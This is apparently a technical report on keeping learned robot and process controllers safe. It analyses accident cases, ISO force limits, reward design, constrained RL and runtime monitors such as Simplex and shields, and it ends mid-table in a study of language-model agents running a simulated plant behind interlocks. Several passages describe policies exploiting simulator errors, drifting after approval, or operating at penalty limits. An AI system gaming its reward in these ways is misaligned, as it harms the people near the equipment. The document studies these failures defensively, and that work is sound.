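In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packaging plant in Goseong county crushed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and was checking this one. *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (The Korea Times, 2023) carried an early report that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was handling. The story spread as an example of artificial intelligence mistaking a person for an object.

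The police rejected that account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of the local investigation says the robot was a simple machine for moving boxes onto pallets and had no advanced AI. Another officer said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security footage indicated that the man approached the robot holding a box, which probably triggered the robot's box sensors. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* adds that the company had postponed the test by two days because of reported sensor problems.

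At the time of these statements, the police were still investigating technical defects and human error, so the reports don't establish a final cause or show that a classifier made a mistake. But the officer's account illustrates how a load can create danger, since a sensor designed to find boxes can respond correctly to a box while a person is holding it.

*작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reports another worker's death in the same county in September 2026. Staff at a food plant had stopped a palletising machine to fix a problem and told everyone to leave. They restarted it without noticing a man who was still tidying products on a pallet inside. The authorities were still investigating, and the report does not mention a classifier. A detector that could block a restart but not authorise one might have helped, if it recognised a person working among the goods.

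### The Uber test vehicle

The best-documented case of software deliberately delaying a stop comes from road transport. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reconstructed what the automated driving system did:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Result |
|---|---|---|
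| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her for the first time |
| 5.2 | Other | System predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Still predicts no movement |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Loses her tracking history at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Loses the history again |
| 1.5 | Other | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognises the emergency but suppresses braking for one second |
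| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The system first detected the woman about 110 metres away, roughly four times the distance the car needed to stop at the system's maximum braking rate. But it discarded her earlier positions whenever its classification of her changed, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

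Uber had added the one-second delay, called action suppression, as a fixed rule rather than a learned one, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the human operator took over if necessary, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

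By the time suppression began, the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limits, but braking could still have made the impact less severe. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from about 39 to under 20 miles per hour. The system's design did not allow maximum braking merely to soften a collision. According to the NTSB, Uber later removed that restriction and made the software keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes.

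A robot cell could have a similar fault if its gate restores the stop only after two consecutive "person" results, to avoid false alarms. If the classifier alternates between "person" and "pallet" as a worker walks in behind a load, the robot never stops. One "person" result should restore the stop immediately, and withholding it should require a long, unbroken run of "pallet" results.

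## How do reinforcement-learning policies set torque limits, and how do they exceed safe force?

An arm hurts someone if the torque limit set by the policy is too high when the arm touches them. The highest safe limit depends on where along the arm the contact happens, which part of the body it involves and how fast the arm is moving.

### From joint torque to contact force

Some of a joint's torque holds up the arm and accelerates its load, and only the remainder can press on a person. If the joint pushes at right angles to a lever arm of length *r*, the steady force at the contact is:

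F = (τ_limit − τ_motion) / *r*

Suppose the motion requires 60 newton metres and the limit is 172. The remaining 112 newton metres give a contact force of 140 newtons at 0.8 metres. If a policy raises that remainder by 20%, the force also rises by 20%, to 168 newtons. If it instead raises the whole limit by 20%, the force rises by 31%, to 183 newtons, because the motion still requires only 60 newton metres and the entire increase adds to the contact force.

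A given torque produces more force closer to the joint's axis. The same 112 newton metres would press with 280 newtons on a person trapped 0.4 metres from the joint, so a limit that is safe at the gripper may be unsafe at the forearm. In an arm with several joints, a contact loads each joint according to its own lever arm, and the first joint to reach its limit gives way. Raising one joint's limit may therefore not increase the force until the policy also raises another's, so testers can't check the joints one at a time.

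Some robots, such as the KUKA iiwa, monitor external torque directly. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) set the iiwa to stop at 10 newton metres in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*. At the arm's full reach of 0.8 metres, this limit corresponds to a steady force of only 12.5 newtons, but a collision can produce far more because a moving arm takes time to stop.

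### How much force the body may take

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits the force a robot may exert on each part of the body. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list its values for twelve regions, including these:

| Body region | Maximum force (N) | Spring constant (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
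|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 |

The spring constant is the stiffness of the tissue. The effective mass is how much of the body's mass has to move when the robot hits a given part. For the thigh, it is the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull a leg away.

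Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the force limits largely to a University of Mainz study of 100 healthy adults, which measured the pressure at which pain began. The limits are therefore thresholds for pain, which are lower than those for injury. They apply to slow, sustained contact, and the specification generally allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second.

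The limits now also appear in ISO 10218-2:2025, the safety standard for industrial robot applications. According to its foreword, the new edition incorporates the safety requirements of TS 15066 (ISO, 2025), and Zanella and colleagues report that it includes the contact limits unchanged, as Annex M. ISO labels that annex "informative", meaning it is guidance and not a requirement in itself.

The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, which includes the tool, workpiece and program, can be collaborative. This suits torque policies because the same torque can be safe with one tool and unsafe with another. A narrow gripper edge concentrates the force on a smaller area, so it can exceed the specification's separate pressure limits at a force that a broad, padded surface could apply safely.

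### How fast the arm may move

The torque limit determines how hard the arm can keep pushing, but the force of the first impact depends mainly on speed and mass. Suppose a robot of effective mass *m*_R hits a body part of effective mass *m*_H at speed *v*. When the tissue is most compressed, the two are moving together, and the tissue has absorbed an energy of ½μ*v*², where μ = *m*_R*m*_H / (*m*_R + *m*_H). A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within its limit:

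*v* = F_max / √(μ*k*)

Svarny and colleagues apply this to a UR10e, an arm with about 30 kg of moving parts. Under TS 15066, effective mass is half the moving mass plus the payload, or 15 kg for the empty arm. If the arm pins a hand against a table, the hand cannot recoil, so μ is 15 kg. With *k* at 75,000 newtons per metre, the arm may then move at up to 0.13 metres per second under the sustained limit of 140 newtons, or 0.26 under the brief limit of 280. If the hand is free to recoil, its 0.6 kg mass reduces μ to about 0.58 kg, and the arm may move at up to about 1.3 metres per second under the brief limit.

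Torque does not appear in this formula, but a higher torque limit lets the arm accelerate faster. If 20% more torque is available for acceleration over the same distance, the arm is moving about 10% faster when it hits, and the impact force is about 10% higher. A policy that controls only the torque limit can therefore also increase the impact force, unless something else caps the speed.

The formula often gives a lower speed than the force limits require. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions and found that in some cases the arm could move at up to four times the calculated speed without exceeding those limits. But Zanella and colleagues point out that the rule for estimating the robot's mass gives too low a value in some postures, which makes the permitted speed too high. A plant that relies on these limits should measure the forces in its own cell.

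### What the policy learns to do

A torque policy might take the measured contact force and the distance to the nearest person as inputs, in addition to joint positions, speeds and load. Its reward could be a reward for speed minus a force penalty of β × max(0, *F* − F_limit), where β is the penalty per newton above the force limit.

A research system called ContactRL shows how hard it is to choose these numbers. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a simulated UR3e arm to pick small objects from a person's palm. The policy observes the positions of the gripper and the hand and the gripper's velocity, and chooses the next small movement. It adjusts the robot's motion, not a torque limit. The researchers tried several rewards and counted how often the force on the hand exceeded 50 newtons:

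| Reward | Contacts above 50 N |
|---|---|
| Reaching the object only | 52% |
| Reaching the object and low force | 13% |
| Both, plus terms for smooth motion and a slower final approach | 0.2% |

Even the final reward has no boundary at 50 newtons, because its expressions for forces below and above that threshold both simplify to 50 minus the force. That term has a weight of two, and reaching the object earns 500 points. On these two terms, a grasp that presses on the hand with 100 newtons earns 400 points, and the total falls to zero only at 300 newtons. A gentler grasp earns more, so training reduces the force. But if the policy never found a gentle approach, it would still score better by hitting the hand than by missing the object.

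*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a 100-point penalty for a collision does not rule out collisions if the expected reward for risking one is larger.

### Tuning below a limit, or moving it

As explained earlier, a policy that sets the safety limit is far more dangerous than one that only chooses values below a fixed limit. Most published experiments don't study policies that set the limit. ContactRL and the three other robot systems described below adjust motion, speed or stiffness, but none changes a safety-rated torque limit, so they are only indirect evidence about policies that would.

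Adjusting a robot's stiffness does not by itself limit force. A compliant controller acts like a spring between the arm and its target position, so the force grows with the distance between them. With a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre, a target 5 centimetres beyond an obstacle produces 20 newtons, and a target half a metre beyond it produces 200. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *SHaRe-RL* about policies that learn to vary stiffness.

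*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) describes a policy that guides a simulated arm as it pushes a peg into a slanted hole. The policy requests a controller gain, which sets the arm's stiffness, and a separate layer clips each request to a permitted range. The policy also receives a force limit, but nothing enforces it, and He and Deng state that compliance with it is learned and not guaranteed. Learning the gain may add little, since the system retained most of its performance when they replaced the policy's requests with one constant value and kept the clipping.

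*FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to changing a limit. It trained policies in simulation for assembly tasks and tested them in more than 1,000 trials on real robots. Each policy receives a force threshold and learns to stay below it. In 45 trials of inserting an 8-millimetre peg, force averaged 5.5 newtons and peak force averaged 12.8. Without force measurements, those averages were 7.1 and 14.2, and the success rate was nearly the same.

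The force needed to insert some connectors isn't known in advance. For these, the system starts with a threshold of 7.5 newtons, then raises it and tries again if the policy runs out of time before predicting success. This is reasonable for a stiff connector inside a fence, and the forces are small. The same rule would be dangerous for a limit that protects people, because if someone's finger were blocking the part, the robot would push harder on each attempt.

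Tightening work mainly involves controlling torque, but the examples are more conventional. The bolting robot in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) turns the bolt at constant speed until the measured torque reaches a preset target. In *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024), a robot turning valves uses past data to choose between a fast, low-torque strategy and a slower, high-torque one. It loosened needle valves 36% faster than the baseline. However, it did not use reinforcement learning, and its choice of strategy does not change a safety limit.

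### A limit on the average

*Constrained reinforcement learning* replaces the penalty with an explicit limit. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, called a constrained Markov decision process. It has a reward and a separate cost, which here could be the contact force. Training looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

maximise *J*_r(π), subject to *J*_c(π) ≤ *d*

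*J*_r and *J*_c are the expected total reward and cost, and *d* is the limit on the cost. The usual method combines them into one score, *J*_r − λ(*J*_c − *d*), and adjusts λ during training. λ grows while the cost is above *d*, which gives the cost more weight, and shrinks once the cost is below *d*. The engineer therefore chooses *d* and does not have to guess the right penalty.

Training a policy with safety constraints can work well. In 5,000 episodes, the simulated robot in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) broke none of its hard constraints, which included one on excessive impact force. It exceeded one softer limit 6.45% of the time, compared with 52.91% when trained without that limit. The paper notes that these percentages measure how often the robot exceeded a limit, but not by how much.

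A policy can satisfy a constraint on expected cost and still exceed the safe force in individual contacts. Suppose each episode has one contact and the cost is its peak force. If 1% of contacts reach 300 newtons and the rest reach 100, the mean is 102 newtons, which satisfies a limit of 140. Yet in a cell with 50 contacts a week, the policy would hit someone with 300 newtons about once a fortnight. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such a constraint does not guarantee the safety of every run, and that developers can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of runs.

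Stricter constraints exist. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) separates limits on the expected cost from limits on the chance of a violation and limits that must hold in every state. Another option is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) defines as the average cost in the worst fraction of episodes. These constraints give different verdicts on the same contacts:

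| Constraint | Value in the example | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean force at most 140 N | 102 N | Yes |
| Mean of the worst 5% at most 140 N | 140 N | Just |
| Mean of the worst 1% at most 140 N | 300 N | No |
| At most 0.1% of contacts above 140 N | 1% | No |
| Every contact at most 140 N | 300 N | No |

CVaR is an improvement only if the engineer chooses a small enough fraction. At 5%, it averages each dangerous contact with four ordinary ones, which lowers the result. Engineers can also keep the standard method and change the cost, assigning 1 to every contact above 140 newtons and 0 to every other contact. The expected cost is then the probability of a violation, so they can set the limit *d* to 0.001.

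A low mean force can be misleading. Mulkana and colleagues compared their policy, ContactRL, with one trained by constrained policy optimization (CPO). CPO had a lower mean force than ContactRL, 6.1 newtons against 9.9, but its standard deviation was 44 newtons against 15, and it exceeded 50 newtons in 2.41% of cases against 0.2%. Those rates reflect only seven violations against one, so the ranking is uncertain. A second constrained method had the same 0.2% rate as ContactRL but completed only 56% of its handovers, compared with ContactRL's 87%.

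### When the simulator is wrong

A policy trained in a simulator can learn behaviour that earns a high reward only because of the simulator's errors. One possible source of error is a time step longer than the impact. In the spring model above, a blow to a free hand lasts about 9 milliseconds, while Mulkana and colleagues' simulator advances in steps of about 17 milliseconds. If a simulator averages the force over a step of that length, an impact that peaks at 280 newtons is recorded as 93 newtons. A policy trained on such readings could learn that short, hard blows are acceptable.

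The simulated hand in ContactRL was also a flat plate weighing half a kilogram. In tests on the real robot, only half of the movements ended within a centimetre of their target, but the forces stayed below 10 newtons in all 360 handovers from 12 volunteers. This is the best evidence from human participants among these experiments. However, a fixed cap limited the arm's kinetic energy (see "Which designs stop the component's mistakes from causing harm?"), so the result supports the safety of the whole system and not of the policy alone.

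He and Deng tested what happens when contact differs from the training conditions. They counted an insertion as successful only if the force stayed within its limit throughout:

| Condition | Learned policy | Fixed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| Contact 25% softer | 94.8% | 34.6% |
| Contact 25% stiffer | 32.5% | 0.7% |
| Friction of 1.25 (training went up to 1.10) | 14.9% | 0% |
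| All the tested changes together | 0% | 0% |

The learned policy never did worse than the fixed gain, so these results do not favour returning to it. But the policy's success rate fell from 86% to 15% when friction was only 14% above the highest value in training. Operators would have trouble noticing such a change because neither they nor the policy observe friction directly. Developers can train on a wider range of conditions, but they still have to choose the range. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) requires a simulator both to reproduce the real dynamics and to cover the operating environment (see "What evidence can show that the error rate is low enough?").

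### New loads, new tools and worn joints

A policy can also become unsafe when the robot's load changes. If the UR10e picks up its maximum payload of 12.5 kg, its effective mass under the TS 15066 rule rises from 15 to 27.5 kg. At 0.26 metres per second, this increases the calculated force on a pinned hand from 280 to about 380 newtons. A policy that observes only joint positions and speeds would have no basis for slowing down.

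A policy that does account for the load can make a different mistake. Suppose it raises the torque limit so that the arm can lift a 12.5 kg box, and the gripper then drops the box. Until the policy lowers the limit again, the arm can use the torque that held up the box to push upwards with 123 newtons (the weight of the box) on top of the 140 newtons it could already exert.

Changing the tool alters the geometry as well as the mass. With a longer tool, the same torque produces less steady force at the tip, so a policy could raise the torque limit. If contact then occurs at the elbow, where the lever arm has not changed, the force is higher than before.

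A worn joint can lose more of the motor's torque to friction, so less of it reaches the contact. Noseworthy and colleagues prepared their policies for friction by making the simulated robot ignore small force commands, and the policies could learn to command more force in response. This helps with assembly but is risky if friction later falls. Suppose a worn joint loses 20 newton metres to friction, and a policy has raised the torque limit from 172 to 192 newton metres to restore the usual contact force of 140 newtons. If servicing then cuts the friction to 5 newton metres, the same limit allows about 159 newtons. A plant should therefore recheck contact forces after repairs as well as after faults.

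### Exploration on the real robot

According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), developers typically cannot guarantee that a deep-learning policy will never violate a constraint during training. Violations are harmless in a simulator, but during fine-tuning on a real robot they could injure anyone within reach.

Stranghöner and colleagues trained a policy on a real UR3e arm to insert industrial connectors with clearances of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. An operator could take control at any time, and a fixed layer limited the commanded force to 30 newtons in free movement and about 5 newtons in contact. The robot learned the task within three hours and became faster than the skilled person who had demonstrated it. Training on real hardware can therefore be practical when fixed force limits constrain exploration. However, the mathematical guarantee assumes that the measured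 force equals the last commanded force, which ignores the momentum of an arm that has just hit something.

### Rewards that favour the limit

If the penalty starts only above the force limit and higher force saves time, the best-scoring policy works exactly at the limit. Real forces vary from one contact to the next, so if they scatter evenly around a limit of 140 newtons, half the contacts exceed it.

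He and Deng's main force penalty begins at 90% of the limit, which leaves a margin. Even so, their policy used more force as they raised the limit. At 6.5 newtons, the tightest limit in training, it completed the insertions but stayed within the limit in only 36.9% of them. At 5.5 newtons, it never stayed within the limit but still finished most insertions. People would usually want a robot to stop when it cannot do a task within the limit, but He and Deng had not trained the policy to refuse such tasks.

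### Learning after approval

A policy that keeps learning in the factory can drift away from the version that engineers tested. Its feedback is also unbalanced, because every cycle rewards speed but contacts with people are rare. Suppose a robot makes 20,000 cycles a month and touches someone once. If a higher torque limit adds 0.1 points per cycle and a painful contact subtracts 1,000 points, raising the limit adds 2,000 points a month and subtracts at most 1,000. In a month without contacts, there is no penalty to indicate that the new limit is unsafe.

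Workers' caution can therefore make the policy more dangerous. If people stay away from the arm because it has become faster, the lack of contact makes the higher torque limit look safe, even though it could injure someone who has to reach in to clear a jam.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy before testing it and to treat each retrained version as a new policy. This fits the TR 5469 table described earlier, which allows online learning only at level D. EU law also regulates changes that a machine makes to its own safety settings (see "What do standards and the law require?").

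## Which designs stop the component's mistakes from causing harm?

Freezing and testing a model does not remove its errors, so engineers also design the surrounding equipment to limit the harm they cause. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes an architecture that tolerates failures as preferable to efforts that improve only the model. It gives three options, which plants can combine: a back-up function built without AI, a supervisor that restricts the model's outputs, and redundant models that vote.

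### Adding protection but never removing it

Under *one-way authority*, a model may add protection but cannot remove any. In the robot cell, engineers can wire the classifier in parallel with the light curtain:

stop = curtain trips OR classifier detects a person

If the classifier can only add stops to those triggered by the light curtain, the cell is still as safe as with the curtain alone when the classifier misses a person. The wiring has to enforce this limit, because if both run on one controller, a software fault in the classifier could overwrite the curtain's stop command. The classifier therefore needs a separate output that the stop circuit can read only as "stop" or "no change".

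The drawback of this design is spurious trips. If 200 pallets pass in a shift and the classifier mistakes 1% of them for people, it stops the robot twice a shift unnecessarily. The design also cannot reduce the number of stops, which is what many buyers want.

Engineers must define "more protection" separately for each hazard. For example, a model that cut the reactor's feed at 4.00 bar as an extra precaution would remove the cooling that the feed provides.

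### A fixed limit on the output

A fixed safety limit clips whatever the model outputs. For a torque policy:

τ_drive = min(τ_policy, τ_max)

In the previous section's example, a torque limit τ_max of 172 newton metres let the arm press with 140 newtons at 0.8 metres. If the policy outputs 206 newton metres, the drive still receives 172. The limit holds however wrong the policy is, provided the policy cannot change τ_max.

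The torque limit must also be low enough for contacts closer to the joint. Keeping the force to 140 newtons at 0.4 metres from the joint requires a limit of 116 newton metres, 60 for the motion and 56 for the contact. With that limit, the arm could press with only 70 newtons at 0.8 metres. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a model so tightly that it merely mimics the limiter, which cancels the benefit of having a model.

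A torque limit does not limit the arm's momentum either, so the ContactRL handovers used a separate cap on its kinetic energy. In the spring model used earlier, keeping the force on a pinned hand below 280 newtons requires capping that energy at about 0.52 joules.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, a learned controller runs the equipment until a supervisor hands control to a simpler back-up controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a switching rule in which the supervisor predicts the next state under the learned controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the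 command goes through. Otherwise, the back-up controller's command replaces it.

The safe set must be smaller than the set of states that are harmless now. Suppose the reactor pressure can rise by up to 0.1 bar a minute, the back-up controller needs four minutes to halt the rise, and the supervisor checks once a minute. The pressure could climb another 0.5 bar after the last good check, so the supervisor must switch at 3.5 bar to keep it below 4 bar. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) therefore bases the switching decision on the back-up controller's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which it can bring the system back.

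That region shrinks when equipment fails. In one simulated fault, the hydrogen vent can open only 20% of the way, even when the back-up controller commands it to open fully. Switching to that controller at 3.5 bar may then be too late, so the plant still needs the interlock and relief valve.

Two research designs show that Simplex can prevent a neural controller's mistakes from causing harm. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) applies it to a reinforcement-learning controller for a small local power network. The paper proves that the back-up controller is safe and uses the proof to derive the conditions for switching to it automatically. The power network stayed safe even when the neural controller was attacked, and the paper reports that the switching conditions were not overly conservative. *The Black-Box Simplex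 Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. In its case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. Both guarantees depend on an accurate model of how the system behaves and on correct measurements of its state.

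Simplex suits torque policies and process controllers better than camera classifiers. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks. The back-up for a pallet classifier is therefore to let the curtain stop the robot, and the hard part is deciding when to distrust the classifier.

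### Correcting each action

A *shield* checks every action and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one, usually the closest available. This can interfere less than handing over control completely. One way to build a shield is with a *control barrier function*, *h*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The shield allows only actions that satisfy:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*, where α > 0

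Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all.

Suppose an arm moves along a straight track towards a line, with people on the other side. Let *h* be the distance *d* to the line. If the arm approaches at speed *v*, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*d*. With α at 1 per second and a policy that always outputs 0.8 metres per second, the shield works as follows:

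| Distance to the line | Highest permitted speed | Speed applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee fails if the arm cannot slow down as fast as the formula requires. With α at 10, the shield first intervenes 8 centimetres from the line, but an arm that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 16 centimetres to stop from 0.8 metres per second. Engineers can fix this by including the braking distance in *h*, for example with *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), where *a* is the braking rate.

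A shield designed around a fixed line protects people only while they stay behind it. Protecting people who move is harder. If someone walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by 1.6 metres each second even when the arm is still. With α at 1, no forward speed satisfies the condition once the person is within 1.6 metres, so the arm would have to stop early or back away.

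*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists two practical drawbacks of barrier filters: chattering and the computing time needed to solve an optimisation problem at each step. TR 5469 adds that barrier methods do not actively steer a system back towards safer states. It suggests using the barrier to trigger a switch to a conventional controller, which combines the barrier filter with Simplex.

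### Suppression with a second signal and a time limit

Some learned gates exist to withhold protection, so one-way authority would defeat their purpose. A plant can still restrict when they may do so. In the reactor, it could let a filter hide a pressure alarm only while all of these conditions hold:

- The model classifies the alarm as a nuisance.
- A second pressure transmitter, with its own connection to the vessel, reads below 3.15 bar.
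- A timer that started with the suppression has not run out.

The filter can then still hide alarms caused by one noisy sensor, but not alarms caused by a harmless load change that takes the true pressure to 3.22 bar, because both transmitters would read 3.22. The plant gives up this part of the filter's benefit because the model cannot reliably distinguish that load change from a heater fault.

The timer that limits suppression has to leave the operator enough time to respond. If the pressure rises by 0.04 bar a minute, it takes 20 minutes to go from the alarm at 3.20 bar to the interlock at 4.00 bar. An operator who needs ten minutes to respond must receive the alarm within the first ten, so five minutes might be a sensible limit. If the pressure can rise by 0.1 bar a minute, the operator may have only eight minutes, so the plant should not suppress the alarm at all.

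A time limit on alarm suppression is useless if the model can renew the suppression whenever it expires. Renewal should be possible only after an operator approves it or the alarm clears. The display should show which alarms the model is suppressing and how much longer each will stay suppressed.

In the robot cell, the second signal could come from the conveyor's muting sensors. The cell would then use conventional muting, with the camera only adding a check for people. This is safer, but it does not help with the crooked loads that upset the muting sequence.

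### Two gates with shared errors

Another option is to require two learned gates to agree before they withhold a stop. Suppose each wrongly withholds it on 1% of real demands. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of demands. But if a fraction β of each gate's errors has a cause that affects both, the probability is:

*s*_both = β*s* + ((1 − β)*s*)²

With β at 10%, the shared errors contribute 0.1% and the independent ones about 0.008%, for a total of about 0.11%.

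| Share of errors with a common cause | Both gates wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% |

To meet SIL 2, the robot cell can have at most about one error in 5,700 crossings, or 0.018%. Two gates achieve this if their errors are independent, but if 10% of the errors are shared, the combined error rate is about six times the limit. A third gate hardly helps if the common causes affect it too, because the shared errors still occur in 0.1% of crossings.

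Models trained on similar data tend to share errors because the data has the same gaps. If both training sets contain few kneeling people, both models will probably be poor at detecting them. Shared labelling mistakes have the same effect, and so does starting from the same pre-trained network. Two models can also fail together because some images are hard. Suppose 2% of demands involve hard images, such as someone kneeling in poor light, and each model misses 45% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Each model then misses about 1% overall. Even if the models err independently within each group, both miss about 20% of the hard cases, or 0.4% of all demands, which is 40 times the rate that full independence would give.

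*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components with ordinary redundancy can still fail together because of shared design faults, and favours using different algorithms or types of sensor. TR 5469 suggests varying the development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. A camera and a thermal sensor are likely to share fewer errors than two cameras, but a plant still has to measure how often both fail together.

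The second gate also reduces production. If each gate independently rejects 5% of genuine pallets, the robot stops needlessly for 9.75% of them, nearly twice as many as with one gate.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can restore the protection when the model may be unreliable. Dario and colleagues distinguish three types, which in the robot cell would do the following:

- An **operating-conditions monitor** checks written limits, such as the light level or the camera's angle.
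- An **out-of-distribution monitor** checks whether the image differs from the training data, for example in brightness or colour.
- An **out-of-model-scope monitor** examines the model's internal values or outputs for signs of an error, such as a label that keeps changing.

The first two cannot catch errors on ordinary-looking images taken under permitted conditions. Written limits are also harder to apply than they seem. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images for runway detection against the intended landing conditions, and only about 64% met them.

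*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for detecting unfamiliar data. Some measure how far an input is from the training data, or estimate how densely the training data cover the region around it. Others use reconstruction error, as the alarm filters described earlier do, or the model's own confidence. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "familiar" as "safe", and note that unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when they resemble the training data. They add that test results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose, and that few studies have verified these methods in safety-critical settings.

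Methods that rely on the classifier itself have a more basic problem, which is that the classifier may not have learned the features needed to recognise an unfamiliar object. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its internal features could identify dogs as unfamiliar. A standard distance measure scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. Larger models and more data did not solve the problem. A network trained to separate pallets from people may likewise have no features that separate a pallet from a worker crouching under a dust sheet. Confidence scores won't catch this mistake if the network gives "pallet" a high score, a limitation that *CORE* (2026) also describes.

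In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety. They recommend judging monitors by how many of the model's errors they catch. A monitor that catches 80% of wrong suppressions reduces *s* from 0.01 to 0.002, but if it also flags 5% of the 200 genuine pallets in a shift, it causes ten needless stops.

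### SafeML

The monitor in the simulated vehicle convoy is based on SafeML, which measures the statistical distance between training data and current data, for example as the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The original version of SafeML collects a batch of recent inputs and raises a warning if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, worked out how large the batch must be. In a driving simulator, they needed about 120 samples, which took four seconds to collect. The distances were several times larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones. But they tested the warning threshold by comparing batches that were mostly or entirely correct with batches that were entirely wrong. Telling these apart is easier than spotting a few errors among many correct predictions. Performance was also much worse for the dangerous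 driving style than for the moderate one.

In the robot cell, a person walks 6.4 metres in four seconds, so a batch monitor would be too slow to protect one person walking in. It could still warn of steam, a dirty lens or new overalls.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues avoid the delay by testing single images. They compare each image's distribution of pixel values in each colour channel with that of the training images for the predicted class. In their convoy simulation, a warning raised the probability of the critical state to 54% in several cases. Without the monitor, the system could misread a speed sign and still rate the situation as fully safe.

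The main test used only images that the classifier had got wrong, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate. That rate could be high, because one image naturally has a narrower range of colours than thousands of images pooled together. Two of the eight warnings in the published examples were false. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also report that the method occasionally misses errors, and it could easily miss one involving a crouching worker whose overalls match the colours of a pallet.

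### Language-model agents above separate interlocks

The OperAItor study combines several of these designs. Vyas and Mercangöz assigned language-model agents to keep the simulated acetone plant running after a fault. The agents receive information from 22 alarms. They can change a controller's target within fixed limits, adjust the feed, start a spare pump or operate certain auxiliary equipment, but they have no command to bypass any of the 11 interlocks or change a trip threshold. The interlocks have their own measurements and override both the agents and the ordinary controllers.

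The study covered 20 scenarios, each with one to three faults, and compared five ways of checking an agent's proposed action. In 400 of the 500 runs, the agents made decisions when new events occurred. These are the numbers of plant stops in those runs, compared with 18 when no agent intervened:

| Model | No check | Review by the same model | Simulation | Written rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
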